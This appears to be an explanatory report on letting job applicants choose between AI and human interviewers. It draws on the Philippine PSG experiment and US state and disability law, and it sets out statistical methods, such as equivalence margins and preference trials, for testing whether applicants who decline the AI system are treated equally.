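The two groups also differed in who decided on the offer. In the human group, the recruiter who interviewed an applicant made the decision, whereas applicants in the AI group got a decision from a recruiter who had never spoken to them. Some of the 12% could come from separating interviewing from deciding, which an employer can do without AI.

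The result should still concern anyone who wants to decline an AI interviewer. At PSG, the human route seems to have given applicants a slightly worse chance of an offer, perhaps partly because the interview was less thorough. The human route was not slower, however. Among people who applied remotely and were eventually hired, AI interviews took place sooner, but recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to make an offer, compared with 2.6 days after a human interview.

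According to the paper's disclosure, PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish. On 1 August 2025, after the experiment had ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist, and he and PSG renewed their research partnership for five years. The paper is dated 18 August. The researchers had registered their plan beforehand, which left them little room to pick a flattering outcome, but an independent replication at another company and in other kinds of work would be useful. These applicants were mostly in their twenties and wanted jobs that consist of talking to strangers on the phone.

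### Applicants who chose a person

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer and 22% (2,824 people) chose a human. Among those who came to a PSG office, 31% chose a human, compared with 18% of those who applied remotely.

The choice was weighted toward the AI interviewer, which was available at any hour, including straight after the invitation, so some people may have chosen it only to get the interview over with. If a remote applicant did not answer the invitation in time, the AI system telephoned, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Some people will find it awkward to turn down an AI system while talking to it.

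The group that had no choice provides a second measure. Jabarian and Henkel used a language model to classify the interview transcripts and found that 5% of applicants in the AI group ended the interview because they were unwilling to speak to an AI. Only an explicit objection counted. (Another 7% of the AI interviews failed for technical reasons.)

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so roughly 22% of the people nobody asked would also have preferred a person, but only 5% objected. An employer that counted only objections would miss about three quarters of the people who wanted a human. Some of them may have had only a mild preference, and others may have hung up without giving a reason.

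The people who chose a human did slightly better on the tests. They averaged 3.37 out of 6 for language and 49.8 out of 100 for analytical skills, against 3.14 and 47.5 for those who chose the AI system. But both groups took the tests after the interview, which could have affected their scores or who dropped out before the tests. Jabarian and Henkel therefore also compared people who chose each kind of interviewer with people who were assigned that kind. The differences were in the same direction, but three of the four were no longer significant after they controlled for other factors.

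The choice also varied with applicants' attitudes to AI. In a survey, 35% of those who expected AI to affect them badly at work had chosen a human, compared with 23% of those who expected it to help them.

How these people fared is much less clear, because the paper's main text does not break down offers by choice of interviewer. Subtracting the other two groups from PSG's total shows that 1,236 of the 13,396 applicants with a choice received offers, or 9.2%. Those who chose a human and those who chose the AI accepted their offers equally often, about 93% of the time. No employer in Europe or the United States seems to have published even this much about applicants who declined an AI interviewer, and the Philippine figures do not identify disabled applicants, who may have the most at stake.

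### What an employer could infer from the choice

In *Choice as Signal*, Jabarian and another economist, Pëllumb Reshidi, use data from the Philippine experiment to model mathematically what happens when employers treat an applicant's choice of interviewer as information. Chicago Booth summarises the paper in *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. In an invented example of the basic problem, an employer hires anyone who scores at least 60 in an interview, and all applicants know which interviewer will give them the higher score.

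| Applicant | Deserved score | With a person | With the AI system | Score after choosing | Score minus 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 55 | 62 | 48 | 62 | 56 |
| Dev | 65 | 58 | 70 | 70 | 64 |
| The man who stammers | 65 | 65 | 50 | 65 | 59 |

If the employer ignores which interviewer each candidate chose, it hires all three. Random assignment would have given each of them only an even chance of being hired, so choice helps the two good workers and also Carla, whom the employer would rather not have hired. Suppose the employer then realises that people pick the interviewer who makes them look better than they are, and deducts six points from every score. It now correctly rejects Carla and keeps Dev, but it also rejects the man who stammers, whose score was never inflated.

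The model has three cases. When employers ignore which interviewer applicants chose, employers lose and applicants gain, because employers make more hires, both good and bad. When employers use the choice without applicants knowing, they hire much better, which helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones. When everyone knows that the choice counts, applicants choose with that in mind, and the gains to employers and strong applicants shrink. Weak applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

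The applicants' choices, the recruiters' decisions and how long people stayed in the job are real data, while the gains and losses come from the model. PSG's recruiters could see what walk-in applicants had chosen, but not whether a remote applicant had chosen an interviewer or been assigned one. PSG told them to judge everyone by the same criteria.

Chicago Booth suggests that policymakers may need to limit how employers use data on which interviewer applicants choose, or require employers to assign interviewers arbitrarily. Arbitrary assignment would stop employers from drawing conclusions from the choice, but nobody could then decline the AI interviewer. In the simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results, but this doesn't help someone who wants to avoid the AI. The remaining option for an employer that wants to offer a real alternative is to let applicants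 choose and draw no conclusions from their choice.

According to the model, that employer will make some worse hires. The effect is probably small if the employer also tests applicants, since the choice then adds only information the tests miss. A manager who guesses what the choice means could easily do more damage. At PSG, the people who chose a human scored slightly higher, while a manager who thinks of them as bad with technology would expect them to score lower.

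### People who never apply

The Philippine experiment began after people had applied, so it missed anyone who saw that an employer used AI and looked elsewhere. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a working paper hosted by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports a field experiment that varied what 4,562 jobseekers were told about how a service would match them with employers. Participation was about a quarter lower when the service disclosed that it used AI than when it said that humans did the matching or when it gave no information. People who hear nothing about AI therefore seem to behave as if a human were in charge.

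The jobseekers' responses were consistent with their expectations about how well AI would match them, what information it would use and how many other applicants they would compete with. These patterns were strongest among people with a background in science or technology, so unfamiliarity with AI does not explain them.

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants wrote job applications and decided whether to submit them under four arrangements: evaluation by a human, by ChatGPT, by a human advised by ChatGPT, or by ChatGPT advised by a human. Participants earned more money for higher-rated applications. Compared with evaluation by a human alone, evaluation by ChatGPT alone reduced the application rate by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. The two mixed arrangements also reduced the rate.

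The effect came mostly from people who disliked competing, a trait the researchers had measured beforehand with a separate task. The women among them received the best ratings of any group when ChatGPT evaluated applicants, yet they applied least often. An employer that trusts its AI system's ratings could therefore be driving away the people the system would rate highest.

AI does not always have this effect. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a field experiment in the technology sector in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. Many of these women expected a machine to be less prejudiced than a person. In the Philippines, 6.0% of surveyed applicants with a human interviewer reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.3% of those with the AI interviewer.

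People may object less to an AI system that asks questions than to one that judges the answers, which would help reconcile these findings with the 78% who chose the AI interviewer. PSG's system made no recommendation, whereas ChatGPT's advice deterred applicants even when a human had the final say. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) also found that people care a great deal about who decides. They had 1,919 American jobseekers choose between hypothetical hiring systems. Human involvement affected the choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

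Human review after a rejection also seems to help, though it can't help people who never applied. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes two studies in which adding a manager's review after an AI-based rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation.

None of these experiments tested whether offering a human interviewer brings back applicants who are put off by an AI interview. An employer could test this by randomly assigning job advertisements to mention only an AI interview or to offer a choice, then counting completed applications. Both versions should disclose the AI system, since otherwise people would just refuse later, at the interview.

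### What the law gives applicants

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, does not guarantee applicants an alternative to AI screening, though it is often described as giving them one. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires employers to notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using an automated tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a disability accommodation "if available". The rule also states that employers need not provide an alternative process, so an applicant who follows the instructions may still have to go through the AI screening.

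The rule also covers fewer tools than many applicants would expect. It applies only if the tool produces a score, ranking, category or recommendation and the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Software that only transcribes an interview does not count. The law would probably not cover an AI interviewer like PSG's, which left all the judging to recruiters.

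California's new rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They are part of the state's privacy law, so they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a covered business must either let people opt out of an automated decision beforehand or let them appeal afterwards to a person who can overturn it. An employer can therefore offer only the appeal, which leaves applicants with no way to avoid the AI system.

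Many employers won't have to offer either one. The requirement does not apply to a tool that an employer uses solely to assess whether an applicant can do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules also don't cover a decision with real human involvement, which means that a reviewer understands the AI system's output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. Where the opt-out applies, the employer must announce it before using the system, describe the alternative process and state that it may not retaliate against anyone for using their rights.

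Colorado passed a stricter law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new version, signed on 14 May 2026, is in force from 1 January 2027 and requires employers to tell applicants when they use an automated system that materially influences a hiring decision. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a rejected applicant can get an explanation of the system's role within 30 days, correction of wrong personal data, and "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The law does not entitle anyone to decline the system beforehand.

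The review has to be commercially reasonable, and the law firm Ogletree questions whether that would include an individual review for each of fifteen people rejected by a CV-sorting tool. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, draft rules from August 2026 gave employers 45 days to complete a review and required them to suspend the rejection in the meantime when possible. That will rarely be possible for a warehouse job that someone else starts the next Monday. The draft also required a trained reviewer who does not use the automated system, which would prevent an employer from rerunning the same software as its review.

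Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that the state attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. The rules presume that an AI system's score influenced the decision if the employer looked at the score before or while deciding. An employer that says its recruiters ignored the score will have to prove it. The review deadlines in the adopted text may differ from those in the draft, so employers should check them.

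Tools used only to summarise, organise or present information for a human are exempt, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, which describes the August proposals. That might exempt an AI interviewer that gives no scores, although one that chooses its own follow-up questions does more than present information. The law in all three places therefore mainly regulates how the employer decides, and an applicant who objects to the AI interview itself has little protection unless he is disabled.

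### Disabled applicants

The Americans with Disabilities Act gives the man who stammers a stronger claim than any of the AI laws. It requires employers with at least 15 employees to make reasonable accommodations for an applicant's known disability, unless that would cause undue hardship. It also requires a test to measure the skill it is meant to measure, and not an applicant's impaired speech, sight, hearing or movement, unless the employer is testing those abilities. If software marks him down for pausing, his score reflects his stammer much more than his ability to run a warehouse shift.

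He may not get a human interviewer, though. An employer can choose among accommodations that work, so it might let him type his answers to the same AI system. That could suit him well, since he was worried about his pauses. It would not suit someone whose disability also makes typing difficult, and it would not help an applicant who objects to AI for other reasons.

To get an accommodation, he also has to tell the employer that he has a disability, before anyone has offered him a job. If the disability isn't obvious, the employer may ask for evidence. The law requires the employer to keep medical information confidential and forbids it to punish him for requesting an accommodation, but an applicant who receives a two-line rejection can't easily find out whether the request was the reason.

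Offering everyone a choice solves much of this problem. Suppose 200 people apply to the warehouse and six need a human interviewer because of a disability. If the employer offers one only as an accommodation, those six have to identify themselves. If it offers one to everybody and 22% accept, as in the Philippines, the six are among 44 people who gave no reason. The employer still has to provide accommodations in both kinds of interview, because a deaf applicant may need captions or an interpreter even with a human interviewer.

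People must also be able to ask for an accommodation. The man's invitation came from a no-reply address, so he couldn't have requested one even if he had known his rights. The law firm Seyfarth points out that notices under Colorado's new law must be accessible to people with disabilities. Because he finds speaking hard, a working email address would help him more than a telephone number that a person answers.

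### A procedure that hides the choice

Suppose the warehouse has ten jobs to fill from its 200 applicants. It could run both routes like this:

1. The job advertisement states that applicants will have an interview of about 20 minutes with an AI system or a person, whichever they prefer, and that nobody who decides on offers will know which they chose.
2. The invitation presents the two options side by side, with neither selected in advance, and gives an address for questions and accommodation requests. Applicants need not give a reason for their choice.
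3. Both interviewers ask the same questions in the same order, with the same permitted follow-ups. Both have to finish the list.
4. Both routes close on the same day, and the warehouse makes no offers until then.
5. An administrator who has no part in the decision puts all the transcripts into one format and removes names, interview times and anything that identifies the interviewer.
6. Managers who interviewed nobody rate each answer on the same scale, with a written example of a poor, an adequate and a good answer for each question. They see no score from an AI system.
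7. The warehouse makes its offers from these ratings. It keeps the record of who chose which interviewer in the scheduling system, where managers can't open it.

Anyone who starts with the AI interviewer can still switch to a human. The AI system should then stop, and the administrator should book a human interview within the same deadline. The administrator should also discard the unfinished transcript so that the managers never see it.

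The common deadline matters more here than it did at PSG, where recruiters made an offer to anyone above a certain standard, so an early offer did not take a place from someone interviewed later. The warehouse has only ten jobs. If 156 people choose the AI system and finish on the first day, and one in ten of them is good enough, the warehouse will have 15 or 16 suitable applicants before the first human interview. A manager who makes offers as soon as suitable applicants are found will have filled every job by then.

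Forty-four human interviews of 20 minutes each take about 15 hours. The warehouse should plan for more, because applicants at PSG could get an AI interview almost immediately, and the AI interview loses that advantage when both routes have the same deadline. If 31% choose a human interviewer, as PSG's walk-in applicants did, the interviews take about 21 hours. That is a modest amount of work for ten hires, but a company with 70,000 applications would need a permanent team.

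Human interviewers will find the third step the hardest. PSG's recruiters had the same guide as the AI system and still covered fewer topics. Following a list also makes the conversation stiffer, which may disappoint an applicant who declined the AI system because he wanted to explain himself. A final open question, such as "Is there anything we should know that I haven't asked about?", would give him that chance, but the AI interviewer would need to ask it too.

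The human route also needs the written examples because human raters are not always fair. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI system's did not. If raters score everyone's first answer before moving on to the second, one good or bad answer is less likely to affect a candidate's other scores.

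Managers should work from text because a recording would reveal the interviewer at once. Text also helps the man who stammers because it leaves out his pauses, but somebody has to check the transcript against the recording, since speech recognition may garble what he said. If an applicant doesn't want software to transcribe the interview, a member of staff can type it. A call centre, which needs to hear how people speak, could have a person run a separate speaking exercise in the same way for every applicant and leave the interviews as text.

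Under this procedure, managers lose a human interviewer's sense of the person, and many will dislike that. They could meet the final 20 candidates in person before making offers, as long as all 20 get the same meeting. The AI interviewer would then replace only the first conversation, and the managers would still not know who had declined the AI interview.

Transcripts can reveal the interviewer even after editing, because AI systems and people phrase things differently. The warehouse can check by giving managers 50 old transcripts from each route and asking them to guess whether an AI or a person conducted each interview. Someone guessing at random would rarely get more than 60 of the 100 right. If the managers do better than that, the administrator should remove the interviewer's words and show only the standard question above each answer.

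## Testing whether both routes treat people equally

If the warehouse hides who chose a human interviewer, its managers can't easily penalise those applicants on purpose. But the applicants may still do worse, for instance because human interviewers hurry or skip questions. An organisation that promises people they will lose nothing by declining an AI system has to compare the two routes to know whether it is keeping that promise.

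The two routes will never match exactly, so the test uses an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference the organisation accepts as unimportant. The routes treat people equivalently if the human route is within this margin of the AI route on everything that matters to the people using it. The organisation must set the margin before it sees the data, or it could pick one that the results satisfy.

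### What to compare

| | What to measure | An easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Share of people asking for a person who reach one | Counting only those who joined the queue |
| Time to a person | Minutes from the first request to talking with someone who can settle the case | Counting a callback as no wait |
| Total effort | The person's own time, contacts and repeated explanations until the case closes | Counting only the last call |
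| Cost | Fees, call charges, travel and lost wages | Counting only fees |
| Outcome | Share of cases resolved, money refunded, jobs offered | Treating a closed chat as a solved problem |
| Appeal | Whether people learn how to appeal, how long it takes and how often they win | Looking only at the few who appealed |
| Later treatment | Fraud checks, waits and rejections over the next six months | Stopping when the case closes |

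Leaving out people who gave up can greatly change a result. In their hiring experiment, Avery and colleagues found that 85% of applicants continued when asked only whether they were still interested. When invited to a live video interview with a person, 68% took part, and when invited to record their answers alone, 40% did. An employer that compared only finished interviews would not notice that 60% of the people invited to record their answers had dropped out.

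Customers who accept the chatbot may never need a person. To assess how long customers wait to reach a person, the bank can therefore compare those who declined the chatbot with those it passed to staff because it had failed. To compare the routes as a whole, the bank should measure the time from first contact to result.

The bank should report all seven measures separately. In a combined score, a good refund rate could cancel out a four-hour wait.

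### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose strong applicants get job offers 15% of the time and weak ones 5%, whether a human or an AI interviews them. Half of the applicants on the human route are strong, compared with 30% on the AI route.

| | Strong applicants | Offers if treatment is equal | Offers if the human route carries a 20% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human route | 50% | 10% | 8% |
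| AI route | 30% | 8% | 8% |

Even when both routes treat people equally, the human route appears to favour applicants. The two-point gap is a *selection effect*, a difference that arises because different kinds of people choose each route. If the employer then treats people on the human route worse, so that their chances fall by a fifth, to 12% for strong applicants and 4% for weak ones, both routes have an overall success rate of 8%. Comparing the overall rates would not reveal the harm.

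In customer service, the selection effect may work in the opposite direction. If people with unusual problems tend to ask for staff, the staff can resolve a smaller share of cases than the AI system even if they are better at every kind of case. The raw figures would then make a good human route look bad. There are four main ways to separate selection from treatment, and each misses some things.

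### Random assignment alongside a choice

If a computer randomly assigns each applicant to an AI or a human interviewer, both groups will contain about the same share of strong applicants. A difference in offers too large to be chance must then come from the routes. But the result averages everybody, including the majority who would never have declined the AI system. A manager who dislikes people for *choosing* a human has no reason to penalise those whom the computer assigned to one, so this test could miss the penalty altogether.

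Medical researchers can deal with this by using a doubly randomised (or two-stage) preference trial. They first divide patients at random into two groups. Patients in one group choose their treatment, and the researchers assign treatments to the other group at random. *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (Walter, Turner and colleagues, 2017) explains how to work out from the results how people who chose one treatment would have done on the other, which nobody can observe directly.

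In the hiring example, suppose one applicant in five would choose a human. Among applicants whom the employer assigns to the AI system, 34% are then strong, and 8.4% get offers. This group is a mixture of people who would have chosen the AI and people who would have chosen a human. The choice group shows that people who choose the AI get offers 8% of the time. So

8.4% = 0.2 × *x* + 0.8 × 8%

where *x* is the offer rate that people who prefer a human would have had with the AI system. It comes to 10%. In the choice group they got 8%, so declining the AI system cost them two percentage points, which the raw comparison had hidden.

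The employer can help locate the cause by checking the offer rate among people it assigned to a human interviewer. If 6.7% of them get offers, a fifth fewer than with the AI system, something is wrong with the human interviews. If 8.4% do, the same as with the AI system, the interviews are probably fine, and someone is penalising applicants for their choice.

This design needs a very large sample, because dividing by 0.2 to find *x* multiplies any error by five. Even with 10,000 applicants assigned to the AI system and another 10,000 given a choice, the margin of error on the two-point gap would be almost four points. The calculation also assumes that people who prefer the AI do equally well with it whether they chose it or were assigned to it.

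That assumption could be wrong. *Patients’ preferences within randomised trials* pooled data from medical trials and found that about 57% of participants had a preference. Those assigned the treatment they preferred did about 0.16 standard deviations better than indifferent participants. This may be because the treatment suited them better, or because they were pleased to get it. Nobody seems to have measured whether bank customers do better when they get the route they wanted.

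Many people won't mind either way. In one trial that Walter and colleagues analyse, 69% of patients in the choice group had no preference. An employer should therefore offer "either" as an option and assign those applicants at random, so that it doesn't mistake indifference for a preference for the AI.

The Philippine interview experiment has the right structure for this analysis, with two assigned groups and one that chose. Anyone with the offers broken down by chosen interviewer could repeat the calculation. If applicants had known which interviewer would suit them, those with a choice should have got more offers than the two assigned groups mixed in the proportions that applicants chose. Going by the totals that Jabarian and Henkel published, 9.2% of those with a choice got offers, compared with 9.5% for the mixture. Choice therefore brought no visible gain in offers, though people may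 value it for other reasons.

Random assignment also conflicts with the right to decline. Someone who has asked for a person should not have to talk to a chatbot for an experiment. *A novel preference-informed complementary trial (PICT) design for clinical trial research* points out that people with strong preferences may also refuse random assignment, drop out or switch treatments. The bank could assign only the customers who say they don't mind. That is ethically much easier, but *Taking a chance*, which compares such designs, warns that the results may give a biased estimate for everyone. They would be least informative about the customers who refuse. It would be better to assign a starting route at random and let anyone switch immediately, although switching makes the routes harder to compare.

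### Sending testers

An outsider can't assign a bank's customers to routes, but it can send its own testers. Two testers take the same problem to the same company at about the same time, and one accepts the chatbot while the other asks for a person. They swap roles at the next company so that an unusually persuasive tester doesn't skew the results towards one route. A consumer group can turn a scripted test of waiting times into a test of equal treatment by having half of its testers accept the AI system.

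Testers are good at measuring access, waits, fees and repeated explanations, because they experience all of these themselves. They also remove the selection effect, since they are told which route to take. But they are expensive. At half an hour per contact, 790 pairs of tests would take 790 hours of testers' time. Testers also can't imitate the people most at risk. A fluent speaker reading a script will not discover how the phone line treats someone who stammers, so the organiser should recruit and pay testers who stammer.

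Testers see even less in hiring. For *Essential Work*, Rieke, Janardan and colleagues applied for entry-level jobs at 15 large American employers in 2020 and 2021. They recorded every screen and the web traffic behind it, but could not find out how the employers scored or ranked the answers. They concluded that nobody can fully assess an employer's digital hiring from outside. Sending more applications helps reveal unequal results, but not their cause. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) note that studies of this kind, including an earlier one that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, can't observe the process behind the decisions.

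Secret testing deceives staff and takes time they could give to real customers. Six nine-minute test calls an hour would use up almost all the spare time of the bank's seven-person card team, so real callers would wait far longer. Fake applicants waste interviewers' time and could take a place from someone who needs the job.

There is still a good case for secrecy, because a company that knows when the test is coming can put its best people on the phones that day. The people whom it treats badly usually have no other way to prove it. Testers can also limit the harm:

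- They should use real problems or accounts set up for the purpose. Disputing a genuine payment would be a false claim, and a false benefit claim could be a crime.
- They should spread their contacts thinly, avoid emergency lines altogether, and withdraw from a job competition before the employer makes offers.
- The organiser should report on organisations, without naming individual employees, and tell each organisation afterwards what it did.

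Rieke and colleagues applied under one researcher's legal name, which avoids inventing a person but makes it hard to apply repeatedly. A company testing its own service has an easier task because it can tell staff that tests will take place sometime during the year and promise not to use them for discipline.

### Having the same files judged again

An employer can avoid most of these problems by having new raters judge files it already holds. An administrator hides the route, as in the warehouse's procedure, and gives files from both routes to people who had no part in the original decisions. Suppose the new raters approve files from the two routes equally often, but the employer had approved a smaller share from the human route. Then the raters found the files equally good, and the original decision-makers were harsher on people who had declined the AI system.

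Avery and colleagues used a similar set-up to compare AI with people. The AI system and professional recruiters independently scored the same 1,019 interviews. The recruiters did not know that an AI was also scoring the interviews or that they were part of an experiment, whereas PSG's recruiters knew which interviews an AI had conducted.

Raters disagree even about identical material. When Avery and colleagues had four recruiters rate the same 100 candidates, the correlation between their scores was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each file should therefore go to at least two raters, which doubles the cost.

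Counting approvals is not enough either, because two processes can approve the same number of people but choose different ones. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) ran 191 borderline applications through two AI screening methods, three times each. One method used a single request to a language model, and the other had two AI agents argue for the employer and the candidate. The study adjusted the pass mark so that GPT-5.5 passed the same total number of applications under each method. Under the single request, 43 applications passed all three runs, compared with 36 under the two-agent method, and only 24 passed all six. Chance variation between runs did not explain this, because runs of the same method agreed with each other much more than with runs of the other method.

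Neither method was a human route, and the applications were artificial. But an employer could do the same with its own two routes by sending a sample of files through both and listing who passes only one. If everyone who passes only the AI route has a gap in their employment history, those people are worse off on the human route, even if both routes pass the same number of applicants.

Having blind raters score files again can't reveal harm that happened before the file existed. If an interviewer asked five questions instead of nine, the file will have less information, and the raters will fairly give it a lower score based on what it contains. They also can't see how long the applicant waited or whether other applicants gave up.

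### Adjusting the records

The cheapest method uses records the organisation already has. An analyst compares people on the two routes who are otherwise alike, for example in their problem, account type and the hour they called. In the hiring example, this comparison would show 12% against 15% for strong applicants and 4% against 5% for weak ones, so the penalty of a fifth reappears in both groups.

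This method is only as good as the records' descriptions of people. Suppose the employer's test puts one applicant in five in the wrong group. Among applicants labeled strong, 10.4% get offers on the human route and 11.3% on the AI route. Among those labeled weak, the rates are 5.6% and 6.0%. The penalty now looks like 6% to 8% instead of 20%, and an employer could easily dismiss it. A more elaborate statistical model would not help unless it had better information about the applicants.

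An analyst can also adjust for too much. If human interviewers give unfairly low scores, comparing people with the same interview score will hide the unfairness. The analyst should use only facts recorded before the person chose a route. Even then, people's reasons for asking for a human may not be recorded. Adjusted records are most useful for monitoring between better tests, since a sudden change between months probably has a cause worth finding.

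### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Suppose the bank randomly assigns 800 customers who don't mind which route they get, 400 to each. Staff resolve 78% of their cases and the AI route resolves 80%. The bank had set a margin of five percentage points.

The human route is two points behind. The *standard error*, a measure of how much this difference would vary between repeated tests, is

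√(0.78 × 0.22/400 + 0.80 × 0.20/400) = 0.0288, or 2.88 points

A gap of two points is 0.69 standard errors. If the routes were equal, tests of this size would show a gap at least that large about 49% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.49). That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the difference is not statistically significant. The test did not detect a difference between the routes, but this is not enough for the bank to claim that they perform equally well.

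The bank should instead work out how much worse the human route could plausibly be. The one-sided 95% bound is

−2 − 1.645 × 2.88 = −6.7 points

The data are compatible with the human route being 6.7 points worse. That exceeds the five-point margin, so the bank has not shown equivalence.

This calculation is a *non-inferiority* test, which checks only whether the human route is too much worse than the chatbot. An equivalence test also checks whether it is too much better, which matters if the bank wants to know that people who accept the chatbot aren't disadvantaged. The bound for that second check is +2.7 points, so the bank passes it and fails only the check for people who decline.

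The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, uses the same method for new medicines. Its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which is due to replace its older guidance, allows only a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a treatment, compared with the 5% used here. At 2.5%, the bank's bound would be −7.6 points.

The bank needs more customers. To have an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test, the number on each route is

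*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*h*(1 − *h*) + *a*(1 − *a*)] / (*margin* − *true gap*)²

where *h* and *a* are the true shares of cases that the human and AI routes resolve. If both are 80%, the bank needs about 790 people per route. If the human route is truly two points worse, at 78%, it needs about 2,280, because only three points of the margin remain. A two-sided equivalence test needs about 1,100 per route if the routes are truly equal.

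Testing all seven measures requires even more people. If the routes are equal and each test has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all seven pass is only about 21%, assuming the results are independent. Raising that to 80% requires a 97% chance for each test, which takes about 1,590 people per route for a measure like the resolution rate.

An organisation that treats "no significant difference" as success has a reason to run the smallest test it can. If the human route resolved 70% of cases and the AI route 80%, a test with 50 people on each route would miss the difference about four times in five. Small tests are common, often for good reasons. *Can AI interview?* (2026), for example, randomly assigned people to interviews with an AI system or a human and analysed 41 of them. A study of that size can show a lot about how the interviews differ, but it couldn't show that two routes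 are equivalent.

The same study excluded four AI interviews from a day when the system malfunctioned but kept that day's human interviews. That was reasonable for researchers who wanted to study a working system, and they found that excluding the whole day did not change their conclusions. A bank that did the same would leave out failures its customers experienced.

Careless testing also makes routes look alike. If the bank records one result in ten wrongly, at random, and the human route is really six points worse, the records will show a gap of 4.8 points, just inside the margin. Such errors make success less likely in an ordinary test for a difference but more likely in an equivalence test, which is why the European Medicines Agency treats a trial's ability to detect real differences as critical.

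Switching routes can also make a gap look smaller. If a quarter of the customers who start with the chatbot move to staff, and the bank counts everyone by their starting route, a six-point gap will look like 4.5 points. But if the bank leaves out those who switched, the groups are no longer comparable, because the people who leave may have the hardest problems. *Non-inferiority trials* (Rehal, Morris and colleagues, 2016) found that guidelines often recommend doing both analyses. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations* reports that in real medical trials, counting people as assigned was usually the more cautious choice, despite the standard worry that it hides differences. Customers can switch routes far more easily than patients can switch operations, so the bank should do both analyses and accept equivalence only if both support it.

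### Who sets the margin

The bank would have passed with a margin of seven points instead of five. The choice of margin can therefore decide the result, and statistics can't determine what the margin should be.

Medicine has not solved the problem of how to set the margin. Rehal and colleagues reviewed 168 non-inferiority trials in leading medical journals. Nearly all stated a margin, but only 46% gave any reason for it, and 79% concluded that the new treatment was not inferior. In a 2026 talk, Phillips called the margin "essentially arbitrary" and a negotiated compromise. In practice, he said, it is the largest loss that funders, reviewers and regulators will accept. He did not list patients among them.

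A bank that sets its own margin has an incentive to make it wide, because a worse human route is cheaper. People who decline AI systems would probably choose a margin of zero, but no finite test could confirm that two equal routes meet it. A regulator could set the margin, or the bank could agree it with a panel that includes disabled customers and others who rely on staff. Either way, the margin is easier to judge as a number of customers than as a percentage. If 20,000 customers decline the chatbot each year, a five-point margin allows up to 1,000 more unsolved problems. The panel might accept that for late parcels but not for frozen accounts.

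The margin also has to suit the measure. Five points is modest when 80% of cases succeed. In hiring, where perhaps 9% of applicants get an offer, an employer could cut the chances of people on the human route by more than half and still pass the test. A one-point margin makes more sense, but showing equivalence that precisely would take about 10,100 applicants per route. Few employers have that many, so smaller ones will have to combine several rounds of hiring or rely on blind rating.

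### Waits and small groups

A single average can give a misleading picture of how long people wait. Among people who applied remotely to PSG and were eventually hired, the median time to an interview was 0.32 days with the AI system and 0.51 days with a human, a difference of less than five hours. The mean times were 0.56 and 1.93 days, a difference of about 33 hours. A few people must have waited much longer than the rest for a human interviewer. An employer would hide those long waits if it published only medians, and would make them seem typical if it published only means.

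The bank should compare the median wait for each route and the 90th percentile, which is the wait that one person in ten exceeds, and set a margin for each measure. Percentiles also let the bank include people who gave up. If eight of 100 callers hang up before they reach anyone, the bank can't calculate a proper mean because those eight waits were never completed. It can still find the 90th percentile by counting them as the eight longest waits, because the 90th percentile then falls among the other callers.

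Overall results can also hide harm to particular groups. Bommasani and colleagues studied about four million applications that went through one company's hiring software. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a gap that would not normally prompt an investigation under American guidelines. But when they analyzed each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed an adverse impact on Black applicants, even after correcting for the number of tests. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes a similar pattern in an audit of a public employment service, where overall parity across about 497,000 records masked differences by age, by salary and between people who belonged to more than one group.

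The bank should therefore compare the routes separately for each kind of case and for the groups most likely to need a person, such as disabled customers and those who speak another language. Each group needs its own 790 people per route. If only 20 of the bank's 400 customers on the human route have a speech impediment, the bank can learn almost nothing about them from the test. It can invite more of them to take part, or combine several months of data. Until it has enough data, it should report "unknown" for that group and read the individual cases for problems that a percentage would not reveal.

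### The four-fifths rule

Employers in the United States already use a simple test of unequal hiring. Under guidelines from 1978, federal agencies generally take no action if a protected group's selection rate is at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Bommasani and colleagues apply this *four-fifths rule* but treat a lower ratio as a warning sign only if the difference is also statistically significant. Rieke and colleagues stress that the rule is a benchmark. Agencies can find discrimination on other evidence, and courts have declined to treat the rule as the definition of discrimination.

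The guidelines cover race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability or the choice of a human interviewer. An employer can still use the same calculation to compare the two routes. In the Philippine experiment, the offer rate with a human was 0.89 times the rate with the AI system. That ratio passes the guidelines' test comfortably, since its one-sided 95% lower bound is about 0.85.

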